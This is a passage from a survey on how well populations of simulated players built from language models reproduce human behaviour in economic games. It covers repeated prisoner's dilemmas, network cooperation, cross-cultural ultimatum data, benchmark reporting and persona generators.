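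An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by changing one thing at a time in a public goods game where contributing helps the group but lowers the player's own payoff. A human comparison group would play with the same instructions and payoffs.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant training | Compare base and tuned versions of a model | Free riders are more common in the base version |
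| Habits from pretraining | The same comparison | The base version cooperates at least as much |
| Nothing at stake | Train some copies on the payoffs they earn in play | Only the trained copies show a human-like mix |
| One model in every role | Give copies different personas, with no training | Free riders and cooperators both appear |

The personas must not reveal the trait being tested. A simulated player told that it is selfish will presumably free-ride, but this would show only that it can follow instructions. Personas that describe a person's work, past or choices in unrelated games would make a fairer test.

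Downes and colleagues propose two further controls to test the role of stakes. The first would keep the running balance and arithmetic but drop removal, to show whether agents respond to a real consequence or just to an extra number in the prompt. The second would compare ordinary models, models with consequences inside the game, and models trained on the results of their play. They predict that only the trained models will develop human-like types. They would have to train several copies separately, because a single training run could just as easily teach every copy the same best reply.

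Each simulated player should also fill in the table more than once, after a restart, so that the analyst can tell lasting types from chance. Adding the Lausanne version with computer partners would make the comparison stricter. Among people, 65% cooperated conditionally with both human and computer partners, 9% gave nothing to either, and 7% cooperated conditionally only with people. A simulated population could match the human shares in the ordinary table and still get these combinations wrong.

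## Repeated games: strategies, learning and the spread between players

A contribution table records what a person would do in a single round. When the same people play together repeatedly, even a selfish player may gain by cooperating, because a partner can later reward cooperation and punish defection. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence about a player's preferences. It also depends on the player's strategy, what they expect of the partner and how long the game is likely to last.

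### Five strategies and how to tell them apart

Five strategies recur in research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they differ most clearly in how they respond to a partner who stops cooperating. Suppose the partner cooperates (C), defects (D) twice and then cooperates again.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | C | D | D | C | C |
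| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | C | C |

Win-stay-lose-shift returns to cooperation in round 4 because both players made the same choice in round 3. The same rule makes it do poorly against always-defect, because it cooperates every other round and gets nothing in return.

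In *Strategy Choice In The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2010) asked people to design a strategy that would play in their place, and the designs included tit-for-tat and grim. Asking for a strategy had a negligible effect on how people behaved, which reduces the concern that they make up a rule to satisfy the experimenter. According to *Facing the Grim Truth*, a significant proportion of people always defect, even when the game is likely enough to continue that grim could be an equilibrium.

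The share of players using each cooperative strategy is hard to estimate. Grim's share, for example, fell from 27% to 4% when the list of candidate strategies was longer. The share of people who open with defection is more certain because, apart from mistakes, the first move shows it directly.

### How the shares move with payoffs and the chance of continuing

In their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students each play between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a random partner for each game. After every round, the computer continued the game with a fixed probability of either one half or three quarters. Defecting on a cooperator earned 50 points, cooperating with a defector earned 12, and mutual defection earned 25. Mutual cooperation earned 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session.

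A short calculation shows why these numbers matter. With a three-quarters chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average. If mutual cooperation earns 40, two grim players earn 160 points each. A grim player who meets an always-defector earns 12 once and then 25 a round, or 87 in all, while the defector earns 125. Two always-defectors earn 100 each. If a share *p* of partners play grim and the rest always defect, grim does better when

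160*p* + 87(1 − *p*) > 125*p* + 100(1 − *p*)

which holds when *p* is above 13/48, or about 27%. The same calculation for the other sessions gives the share of grim partners that a player needs to expect before cooperating is worth the risk:

| Points for mutual cooperation | One-half chance of another round | Three-quarters chance |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Never worth it | 81% |
| 40 | 72% | 27% |
| 48 | 38% | 16% |

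The students learned to defect when cooperation was never worthwhile. When it could be worthwhile, but only if more than half of partners cooperated, cooperation did not reliably rise with experience. In the three kinds of session where fewer than half needed to cooperate, cooperation rose on average, though it fell in several individual sessions. It reached high levels only when both the payoff from cooperation and the chance of the game continuing were high enough.

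The pattern holds beyond one university. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers and estimated how often people open with cooperation, depending on the payoffs, the chance of another round and how many games they have already played. The figures below assume that the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector are each half the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

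| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

A much higher chance of another round raises cooperation in the opening round by only about 14 percentage points in the first game, but by 61 points in the fifteenth. Payoffs also matter more as players gain experience. If the temptation to defect grows by an amount equal to the gain from mutual cooperation, opening-round cooperation falls by about 8 points in the first game and 16 in the fifteenth.

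These rates give a rough estimate of how many people use a strategy that opens with defection, most of whom presumably always defect. If people depart from their strategy in 10% of choices, close to the rate that Fudenberg and colleagues found, then by the fifteenth game about 88% use such a strategy when another round is unlikely, 50% when it is as likely as not and 12% when it is very likely. No single share of defectors can therefore be a benchmark for all repeated games. A stricter test is whether the shares in a simulated population change as people's do when the builder changes the payoffs or the chance of another round. The builder must also decide how experienced the simulated people should be, since a newly started language model has no earlier games to learn from.

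### Whether simulated players respond to the future

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) ran part of this test on six models from 2024 and early 2025, using the design of Dal Bó's 2005 experiment. The prompt stated the chance of another round.

| Chance of another round | People | Six models together | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
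| One half | 27% | 38% | 100% | 48% | 2% |
| Three quarters | 38% | 38% | 99% | 37% | 1% |

Cooperation among people quadrupled from the top row to the bottom, while among the models it rose by less than 5 percentage points. A builder who tested only the condition with a three-quarters chance of continuing would have concluded that the pooled models matched people well, because their overall cooperation rate there was within 0.2 percentage points of people's. That close match came from averaging models that behaved very differently, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which nearly always cooperated, to DeepSeek-R1, which nearly always defected.

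Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results also depended on wording. The model cooperated 38% of the time when told the game would last exactly one round, but every time when told the game had a zero chance of continuing after the first round, which is the same game. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future may trigger cooperation in the models even when no further rounds can follow.

People also cooperate more when they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) compared five small open models, each with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, with people who had played 100 rounds. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models cooperated at about the same rate in both conditions, or more often when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 always cooperated.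 Gemma showed the largest drop, from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners, while Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

These percentages should carry little weight individually, because each seems to come from a single run of 100 rounds. The condition with changing partners was also artificial, because the model was told that its opponent would change but played against a copy of itself without a memory. The experiment is better evidence that these small models cooperate too readily than that they misunderstand changing partners. It can't show lasting differences between players, because each model played only one game per condition.

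### A network of simulated players

A much larger experiment can address those differences. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2012 experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors on a network. Each round, players chose one move that applied to all their neighbors. For each neighbor, a player earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise.

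One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbors each. The other was uneven, with 604 players who each had between 2 and 16 neighbors. In one condition, players kept the same neighbors throughout. In the other, the experimenters randomly rewired the connections every round but kept each player's number of neighbors fixed.

The June 2026 paper tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and SmolLM families, all well behind today's best. The models differed widely in how much they cooperated. A version of Llama 4 came closest to people's average cooperation on the lattice, so the paper used it for the other comparisons. Its cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as people's did, but on the fixed lattice its rate differed from the human rate by about 10 percentage points in a typical round.

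The differences between players matched less well. The table gives the average cooperation rate and the standard deviation of individual rates. The last column shows the spread that chance alone would produce over 50 rounds if every simulated player cooperated with the same probability, independently in each round.

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread | Luck alone |
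|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Lattice, rewired | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Uneven, fixed | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 | 0.066 |
| Uneven, rewired | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 | 0.068 |

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues don't state the number of rounds, but the conclusion for the lattice hardly depends on it. On the rewired lattice, coin flips would produce a spread above 0.047 in any game of up to about 82 rounds. Luck could explain the human spread only if the game had lasted about five rounds on the rewired lattice or eight on the fixed one.

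The simulated players on the rewired lattice thus varied even less than coin flips would. The reason appears in how often players repeated their previous move. On the fixed lattice, people did so 64% of the time and the Llama 4 players 58%. Switches from cooperation to defection must roughly balance switches back, so these figures imply how each group behaved after each kind of move:

| Chance of cooperating | People, fixed | Llama 4, fixed | People, rewired | Llama 4, rewired |
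|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cooperating | 51% | 28% | 53% | 18% |
| After defecting | 28% | 30% | 19% | 26% |

People who had just cooperated were much more likely to cooperate than people who had just defected, as one would expect if some people are more cooperative than others. For Llama 4 players on the fixed lattice, their own last move made almost no difference. On the rewired lattice, Llama 4 players who had just cooperated were less likely to cooperate than those who had just defected, which evens out players' cooperation rates over time.

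People's tendency to repeat their choices could explain part of the spread in their cooperation rates, since even identical people with that tendency would end up with different rates. But repetition at the observed level would produce a spread of only about 0.09 over 50 rounds, roughly half of what people showed. Their neighbors can't explain the rest, because the human spread was larger when the neighbors changed every round. Most of the rest probably reflects lasting differences between people.

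The spread between Llama 4 players was close to the spread between people only on the fixed uneven network, where it probably came from the network rather than from differences between the players. Some players had 2 neighbors and others 16, and each kept the same neighbors throughout. When rewiring changed who each player's neighbors were but not how many they had, the spread fell from 0.148 to 0.089. An agent trained on the fixed network could learn that a partner's position predicts their behavior, which may not hold for people.

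The design made lasting differences between players unlikely. Every player ran on the same model, and after the first round the prompt described only the previous round, so a simulated player could not recall any earlier behavior, its own or its neighbors'. The researchers tried adding a student persona, a gender or both, and drawing temperatures at random between 0 and 2, but the results barely changed. Qwen3 32B also varied less than people. These results rule out a few simple fixes, but they don't show what Llama 4 would do with a full history or a detailed persona.

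The paper compares its simulations with a population of coin-flippers who all cooperate at the average human rate. By Wasserstein distance, the coin-flippers were closer to people than Llama 4 was on three of the four networks, partly because their average was set to match the human average. On the fixed lattice, the distance was 0.085 for the coin-flippers, close to that of the paper's best simulation, and 0.101 for Llama 4. If chance explained the human differences on that network, the coin-flippers' distance would be close to zero, so the 0.085 doesn't support Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' suggestion that chance could largely explain them.

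### Responses to neighbors, and the effect of random players

A synthetic population could have the right spread of cooperation rates even if its players responded to their neighbors differently than people do. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore measured how a player's probability of cooperating changed with the share of neighbors who had cooperated in the previous round. They did this separately for players who had cooperated in that round and players who had defected. In people, both relationships were close to linear. In Llama 4, they were often steeper and less regular, and on the fixed lattice, the relationship for players who had just defected sloped in the opposite direction from the one in people.

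The errors were largest after a player had cooperated. The simulated probability of cooperating again was typically off by 40 percentage points on the fixed lattice and 34 on the rewired one. After a defection, the typical errors were 24 and 5 points, respectively. Twenty repetitions on each fixed network gave consistent curves, so an unlucky run does not explain the errors. An agent trained with these simulated players would learn the wrong lesson about how to keep a partner cooperating.

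Some people in the original experiment may have chosen at random, so the researchers replaced 20% of the simulated players with players that cooperated with probability one half in each round. On the lattice, the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human cooperation rates fell from 0.101 to 0.081 with fixed neighbors and from 0.136 to 0.095 with rewired ones. On the fixed lattice, the typical error after cooperation also fell from 40 to 26 points, and changes in average cooperation matched people's more closely. But on the fixed uneven network, the distance rose slightly, from 0.091 to 0.095.

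The random players help partly because they add a lasting difference between players: they cooperate half the time, while the Llama 4 players cooperate less than a third of the time. But some of the improvement is a coincidence, because people who had just cooperated did so again about half the time, as random players do. On the fixed lattice, the error after cooperation kept shrinking as the researchers added random players, down to 3.5 points when they made up 90% of the population. By then, the distance between the distributions of cooperation rates was 0.119, worse than with no random players. Tuning the share of random players to improve one of these measures can therefore worsen the other.

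### Learning about an opponent

Players also differ in how they learn from one round to the next. Rock-paper-scissors isolates this kind of learning, because the only way to win consistently is to predict the opponent. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, which on average wins as often as it loses against any opponent.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used records of 411 people who had played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents. Seven opponents followed a fixed rule in 90% of rounds, such as playing the move that beats the player's last one. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to exploit them. Four language models then played 20 games against each opponent in November and December 2025, with nearly the same instructions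 as the people.

Wang and colleagues searched for computer programs that could predict the players' moves, instead of choosing a theory of learning in advance. They started with a program that chose at random and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite it repeatedly. Their software fitted each version's parameters to part of the data, then scored the version on how well it predicted games left out of the fitting and how simple its code was. The researchers then selected the simplest program that predicted a separate set of games almost as well as the best one. For people and for all four models, the most accurate programs predicted moves better than an established economic model of learning that the researchers had extended for this game.

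All the selected programs learned which moves had paid off and tried to forecast the opponent's next move. They differed in how they made the forecast:

| Player | What the program tracks about the opponent |
|---|---|
| People | How often each move occurs |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often each move occurs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows the opponent's last move |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows the opponent's last two moves |

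Consistent with this difference, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and recognized simple patterns sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. Against the three most complex fixed rules, people did about as well as chance, while these models beat two of the rules. The two hardest adaptive opponents exploited people but not these models. GPT OSS 120B played worse as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't use a long history.

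Besides counting the opponent's moves, the human program learns a separate value for each reply to every combination of the two players' last moves. It can therefore learn to beat a simple pattern without forecasting it. People may do the same or something else, so the program should not be taken as a full account of how they think. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that predict well, not as proof of a mechanism.

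The comparison also leaves out differences between people. Most of them had played only one game, so the researchers fitted one program, with one set of parameters, to the whole group. If a minority of people track sequences as closely as GPT-5.1 and the rest hardly track them at all, a program fitted this way would represent everyone as tracking them moderately well.

Earlier models differed from later ones in skill but showed similarly little variety. Zheng and colleagues had six models play 50-round games against two rule-following opponents. People beat these opponents by an average of 2.0 and 6.4 wins, while the models beat one by 4.5 and lost to the other by 6.4. The later results may differ largely because the models were stronger, but the games were also six times as long and the opponents more predictable. People in the earlier study reacted to wins and losses in several distinct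 ways, whereas many of the models shared the habit of switching, after a loss, to the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one.

Simulated players also learn predictably in auctions. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had 40 simulated sellers per model set a minimum price in each of 60 auctions. The sellers' personas were based on real people's age, gender and field of study. People's prices had a standard deviation of 23.3, compared with 11.7 for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures combine differences between sellers with changes from round to round, so it is unclear which of the two the models lacked. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment, the models' prices followed almost the same course, with correlations above 0.99.

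### Estimating strategy shares for simulated players

Anwar and Georgalos classified GPT-5.2's strategies with the same method used for people. It played mostly tit-for-tat, or a mixture of tit-for-tat and grim when the players chatted once before each game. But GPT-5.2 was the human players' opponent in that experiment, not a population meant to represent them. The network experiment and the other prisoner's dilemma comparisons in this section measured cooperation rates or responses to others, not the share of each named strategy.

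Most of those experiments would be poorly suited to such an estimate. Qwen 2.5 always cooperated with a copy of itself, which fits always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim and win-stay-lose-shift equally well. The games in Zheng and colleagues' experiment lasted four rounds or fewer on average, which leaves little time to see how a player responds to a defection. In the network experiment, players faced several neighbors at once, so an analyst would first have to define tit-for-tat for cases where, for example, two neighbors cooperate and two defect.

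A better experiment would pair both people and simulated players with the same scripted partners, some of whom defect and later return to cooperation. The analyst could then fit the same set of strategies to both groups and compare the share of players using each strategy and the error rates. Each simulated player would also have to play again after a restart, because an estimated mixture of strategies does not prove lasting differences between players. GPT-5.2 produced such a mixture from copies of one model.

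## How stable the human benchmarks are

A human benchmark comes from particular people, usually students at one university, who played a particular game with one another. Someone building a synthetic population might get a different distribution of behavior to match if they measured another society, retested the same people, changed the game or replaced the human partner with an AI.

### How much societies differ

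Students in different countries play the ultimatum game in much the same way, offering 40% to 45% of the money on average and rejecting offers of 20% about half the time. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually with at least a day's wages at stake. Average offers ranged from about 25% to 57% of the money, and responders' behavior varied even more.

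| Society | Average offer | Rejections | Rejections of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 | No such offers |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

The Gnau rejected offers above half nearly as often as offers below it. An agent that had learned to bargain with simulated students would wrongly treat a generous offer to the Gnau as safe.

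Societies with similar averages can also differ widely in how individuals behave. In public goods games, the Tsimane gave 54% of their money on average and students at the University of Michigan gave 43%. But a third of the students gave nothing and another quarter gave everything, while more than nine in ten Tsimane gave something in between. Sorting players into those three groups gives a total variation distance of 0.53 between the two populations. Some of this difference may come from the games, because the Tsimane earned a higher return on money in the pot.

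The Machiguenga and the students played the same version, and the distance between them is 0.26. Two samples of these sizes (21 Machiguenga and 64 students) drawn from a single population would differ by about 0.14 on average, so the evidence for a real difference is modest.

Henrich and colleagues found that offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating in daily life. Age, sex, education and wealth did not consistently predict how individuals played, either within a society or across societies. People who build synthetic populations often base personas on these same traits, so the personas may not differ in the ways that predict behavior. Behavior also differed within societies, with the Hadza offering 40% on average in a large camp and 27% in small ones.

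Punishment also varies between human groups. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods games with 16 comparable groups around the world. Some groups punished only people who gave little, while others punished high contributors just as much. In some groups, this cancelled the usual benefit of punishment for cooperation. According to the journalist Begley, average contributions ranged from 29% in the least cooperative group to 90% in the most cooperative. Some of Teo's Qwen models also tended to punish high contributors. Because some human groups do the same, this looks like a plain error only when the models are compared with a group that punishes just free riders.

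### Ten rounds in Honduran villages

The December 2025 paper *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* covers 2,591 adults in 134 villages. They played ten rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of five, and their total payouts were worth about two to six days' cash income. Each lempira put in the pot returned 0.4 lempiras to every group member, the same rate as in the laboratory games described earlier.

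The villagers' average contributions fell from just over 7 of 12 lempiras to about 6, a drop of roughly 1% of the endowment per round. In the human laboratory data that Teo used, contributions fell by nearly 5% of the endowment per round. A simulation that matched the laboratory rate would therefore overstate the decline in these villages. The villagers did not know how many rounds they would play, which may account for part of the difference.

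The 8.5% share of free riders given earlier is not directly comparable with the 30% from Zurich's contribution tables, because the researchers inferred types from repeated play. Suppose a villager's groupmates give 6 lempiras every round. A villager who matches them and one who always gives 6 will then make the same contributions. A contribution table would distinguish the two, but ten rounds of play may not.

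Estimates of how strongly the villagers responded to one another also depend on the analysis. In one statistical model, people showed almost no response to what the rest of the group had given in the previous round. In another, which looked at changes in each person's giving over time, people gave 0.75 lempiras more for each extra lempira in the others' average. A third estimate, which used the others' contributions two rounds earlier to try to isolate cause and effect, was 1.0 lempiras. The paper favors the third estimate, but those earlier contributions may have been a response to the player's own giving. Someone building a simulation could therefore fit it to any of the three estimates and claim that it matches the human data.

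### Whether simulated cultures differ in the same way

Builders could try to reproduce these differences by telling a language model which society it belongs to. *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) did this for six small-scale societies. The researchers collected web pages about each society, had a language model write a cultural profile from them, and told GPT-3.5 to answer as a representative member. Each of these "synthetic cultural agents" said yes or no to every split of the money in steps of 10%, 100 times per split.

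The profiles changed the model's answers, sometimes in the same direction as the human differences. The Hadza agent rejected low ultimatum offers more often than the Tsimane and Machiguenga agents did, as real Hadza do. But most agents agreed to offer 60% more often than any other share, while the most common human offers in the 15 societies ranged from 15% to 50%. The agents also rejected offers much more often than people did. Without any profile, the model rejected nearly all offers of 30% or less, so the profiles may have only partly overridden its default behavior.

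Results from the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give away, are harder to interpret. The Machiguenga agent agreed to give nothing 20% of the time, compared with 3% for the Aché agent. González Bonorino and colleagues also describe the Tsimane agent as relatively self-interested, although real Tsimane most often gave half. The Yanomami agent accepted only 4 of 1,100 proposed splits. A real player has to choose some split, so these refusals don't correspond to any choice a person could make in the game.

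The differences between agents are statistically significant, but the tests treat repeated answers from one model as separate observations. They show that the profile affects the output, but they don't establish that the output resembles how people in that society behave. The published human results may also have been in the model's training data. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a stricter test in which researchers profile a society that nobody has studied, record the agent's choices, and only then run the experiment with people.

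The researchers also tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and saw no significant gain in reasoning or coherence. All three models are now old, and a current one might get the averages right. But it would still simulate a single representative of each society, with no lasting differences between individual Hadza.

### Whether a person keeps the same type

A benchmark of types is most useful if people keep their types. The Honduran paper cites Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), who described a "cooperative phenotype" that is stable over time and general across different kinds of games. The villagers' behavior was less consistent. Over ten rounds, 47% of them kept their contributions on the same side of 6 lempiras, 10% crossed that line once and 43% crossed it at least twice. Since the average contribution was 6.4 lempiras, many of those crossings may have been small changes by people who always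 gave about that much.

A forecast based on each villager's first three rounds correctly identified 84% of those who finished as high contributors and 70% of those who finished as low ones. This is evidence of lasting differences between individuals, but people stayed in the same groups throughout, so the group may explain some of the persistence.

Differences between players look more or less lasting depending on how much of the change in their contributions the analyst treats as decision noise. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* reports two versions of a model in which each player has a hidden state, high or low, that their contributions reveal imperfectly. A player in the low state has a 99.1% chance of staying there from one round to the next in the first version and a 75.9% chance in the second. Over all nine transitions, the chance of staying low is 92%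 in the first version and 8% in the second. Someone building a synthetic population could therefore use the same experiment to justify giving simulated people fixed types or letting them change every few rounds.

Retesting people on another day can also make stable people look unstable. Suppose there are two types, nobody ever changes, and each test identifies a person's type correctly 85% of the time. The two results will agree for only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of people, so about a quarter will seem to have switched. Before concluding that people are unstable, an analyst should run the same two tests on simulated players with fixed types and see how often they seem to switch.

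A person's type can change from one game to another even if their preferences stay the same, like the free rider in the earlier example who cooperates conditionally once each token returns more. Reasoning levels can also change between games. If the same students had played both Arad and Rubinstein's basic 11–20 game and the variant in which 20 could win the bonus, roughly two fifths or more would have had to change level to produce the reported results, allowing for some sampling error.

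### When people know that the partner is an AI

Most of the human data in this field comes from people playing with other people, but an agent's partners may know that it is an AI. Anwar and Georgalos tested how knowing this affects play in their repeated prisoner's dilemma, run between March and June 2026. Participants played seven games with either GPT-5.2 or other participants, and knew which. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing.

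The table gives people's cooperation rates and the estimated share of each strategy. The last two rows, calculated from those shares, give the average total an agent would earn by always defecting, or by cooperating until its partner defected and then defecting for good. The calculation leaves out people's mistakes.

| | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat before each round | Person, chat before each round |
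|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always-defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always-cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| Agent earns by always defecting | 103 | 121 | 148 | 119 |
| Agent earns by cooperating first | 117 | 148 | 145 | 146 |

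Communication made the largest difference. Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98% of games, while people did so in only 50% to 65%. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. A single conversation before each game raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points and nearly eliminated the always-defect strategy. A synthetic population fitted to one condition would poorly represent people in the other, even though the game and the AI model were the same.

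The effect of the partner's identity is less certain. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games and was no longer statistically significant. Several experiments that Anwar and Georgalos cite found that people cooperate less when they know they are playing with an AI. Chat may explain the disagreement, but the 2026 experiment cannot test this because it had no human pairs who played without chat.

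People's estimated strategies differed more between human and AI partners than their cooperation rates did. The most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and always-cooperate with the AI. According to the calculation, an agent trained on the strategy shares from the human-partner games would learn to cooperate, because always defecting would earn it about 26 fewer points per game. An agent trained on the shares from the AI-partner games would learn to always defect, because that would earn slightly more than cooperating.

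That second lesson is probably false, because few rounds in the AI condition followed a defection, which makes the estimated shares imprecise. The always-cooperate share has a standard error of 12 percentage points, and cooperating would again be the better plan if just over three points of that share were really tit-for-tat players. A builder who treated the estimates as exact could therefore train an agent to exploit people for no good reason.

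The two conditions differed in more than the partner's identity. They ran at different universities, and people had two minutes to chat with the AI but 40 seconds with each other. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first and wrote long messages proposing rules, while a typical message between people was two words long. People may have been responding to this behavior rather than to the fact that their partner was an AI. If so, the benchmark would change again for an agent that behaved differently from GPT-5.2.

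Data from mixed human-AI pairs also needs to be separated by speaker. Anwar and Georgalos report that players carried out only half of their threats to punish, but this result mainly describes GPT-5.2. The figure combines both sides of the chats before every round, and people made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats in those chats. At most about 14 of the 108 threats that the researchers could check therefore came from people.

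If people will recognize an agent as an AI, a population fitted to how people play with each other may be the wrong target. A better target would be a population fitted to how people play with an early version of the agent, under the communication rules that will apply when it is deployed. The builder would need to repeat the measurement if the agent's behavior changed much.

### What a benchmark should state

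A share such as "30% free riders" means little without the conditions that produced it. For the contribution tables of Fischbacher and colleagues, a usable entry would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 44 students in Zurich |
| Game | Public goods game in groups of four; each token returns 0.4 to every member |
| Stakes | Real money |
| Experience | One round, with no earlier games |
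| Partner | Other students |
| Rule for the type | All 21 entries in the table are zero |
| Share of free riders | 30%, with a 95% interval of 18% to 44% |

The entry should include how experienced the players were, because people's behavior changes as they play. In Anwar and Georgalos's games without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. Stakes may matter less than one would expect. Henrich and colleagues cite ultimatum experiments in which stakes as high as three months' income made little difference. Builders should still record the stakes, since that finding may not apply to other games.

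The interval in the last row covers only chance variation in which Zurich students took part. Lausanne's 10% share of free riders has an interval of about 8% to 12%, which doesn't overlap with Zurich's. Neither interval indicates what share to expect in a third city. To estimate that, a builder needs results from several groups who played the same game under the same rules, and an interval that includes the variation between groups. Until such data exists for the people an agent will meet, simulated populations with 10% and 30% free riders are both defensible, and the builder should check whether the agent does well with each.

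## Ways of building a more varied population

Testing an agent in populations with 10% and 30% free riders requires a simulation that can produce free riders. Copies of one model with one prompt rarely produce a lasting mixture of types. Researchers have tried several ways to make simulated people differ, some of which need no human data. Others need a human distribution to match, a large set of recorded choices, or a long record of each person they simulate.

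### Variety without human answers

Paglieri and colleagues built their Persona Generators without using any human responses. A Persona Generator is a program that takes a short description of a setting, a list of traits that should vary, and the number of people wanted. It first has a language model, Gemma 3 27B, sketch each person in a few words, one after another, which fixes where everyone stands on each trait. The model then expands all the sketches into full personas in parallel, which saves time.

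Simply asking a model for diverse personas produced clusters of stereotypes, so Paglieri and colleagues had an automated search improve the program. In each of 500 iterations, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote part of the code. The new version generated 25 personas for each of several settings, which ranged from wearable health devices in 2030 to merchants on the Silk Road. The personas answered a questionnaire about the setting, and their answers turned each persona into a point in space, with one coordinate per trait. The search kept the versions that did best on any of six measures:

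- Coverage is the share of randomly chosen points that lie close to at least one persona.
- Convex hull volume is the size of the smallest region without dents that encloses every persona.
- Average distance is the mean distance between pairs of personas.
- Minimum distance is the distance between the two most similar personas.
- Dispersion is the radius of the largest empty space, so lower is better.
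- Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the personas with an evenly spread set of points, and lower is again better.

Several measures are needed because a program could score well on any one of them without producing a varied population. For example, a few extreme personas would make the hull large but leave the middle empty. All six measures reward an even spread over the possible answers, whether or not people give those answers, so a population with a perfect score may not resemble any human group.

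Paglieri and colleagues compared 1,000 people's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire that measures five broad personality traits, with those of 100 personas from each of several sources.

| Source of the personas | Personas within the human range | Human range covered | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 98% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Generator revised by Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
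| Personas based on US demographic statistics | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Personas with invented childhood memories | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| A name only | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved personas covered the most human variety and came closest to human frequencies, although the search was designed only to increase variety. The other populations were so narrow that increasing their variety also made them more realistic. The evolved generator still missed more than a third of the human range, but some of that shortfall may be due to chance, since 100 personas can't include a close match for every person.

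This test covered questionnaire answers, not choices in games, and it was fairly easy because the program is given the traits it has to vary and can write them into the personas. One persona in a setting about job losses from AI describes its own sense of threat as "sky-high at 0.91". When such a persona reports feeling threatened, the model is only following that description. A builder could list willingness to contribute as a trait and would probably get some free riders, much as Manning and Horton got different depths of reasoning by asking for them. The questionnaires can't show whether those free riders would start giving if giving cost them less, as some people do.

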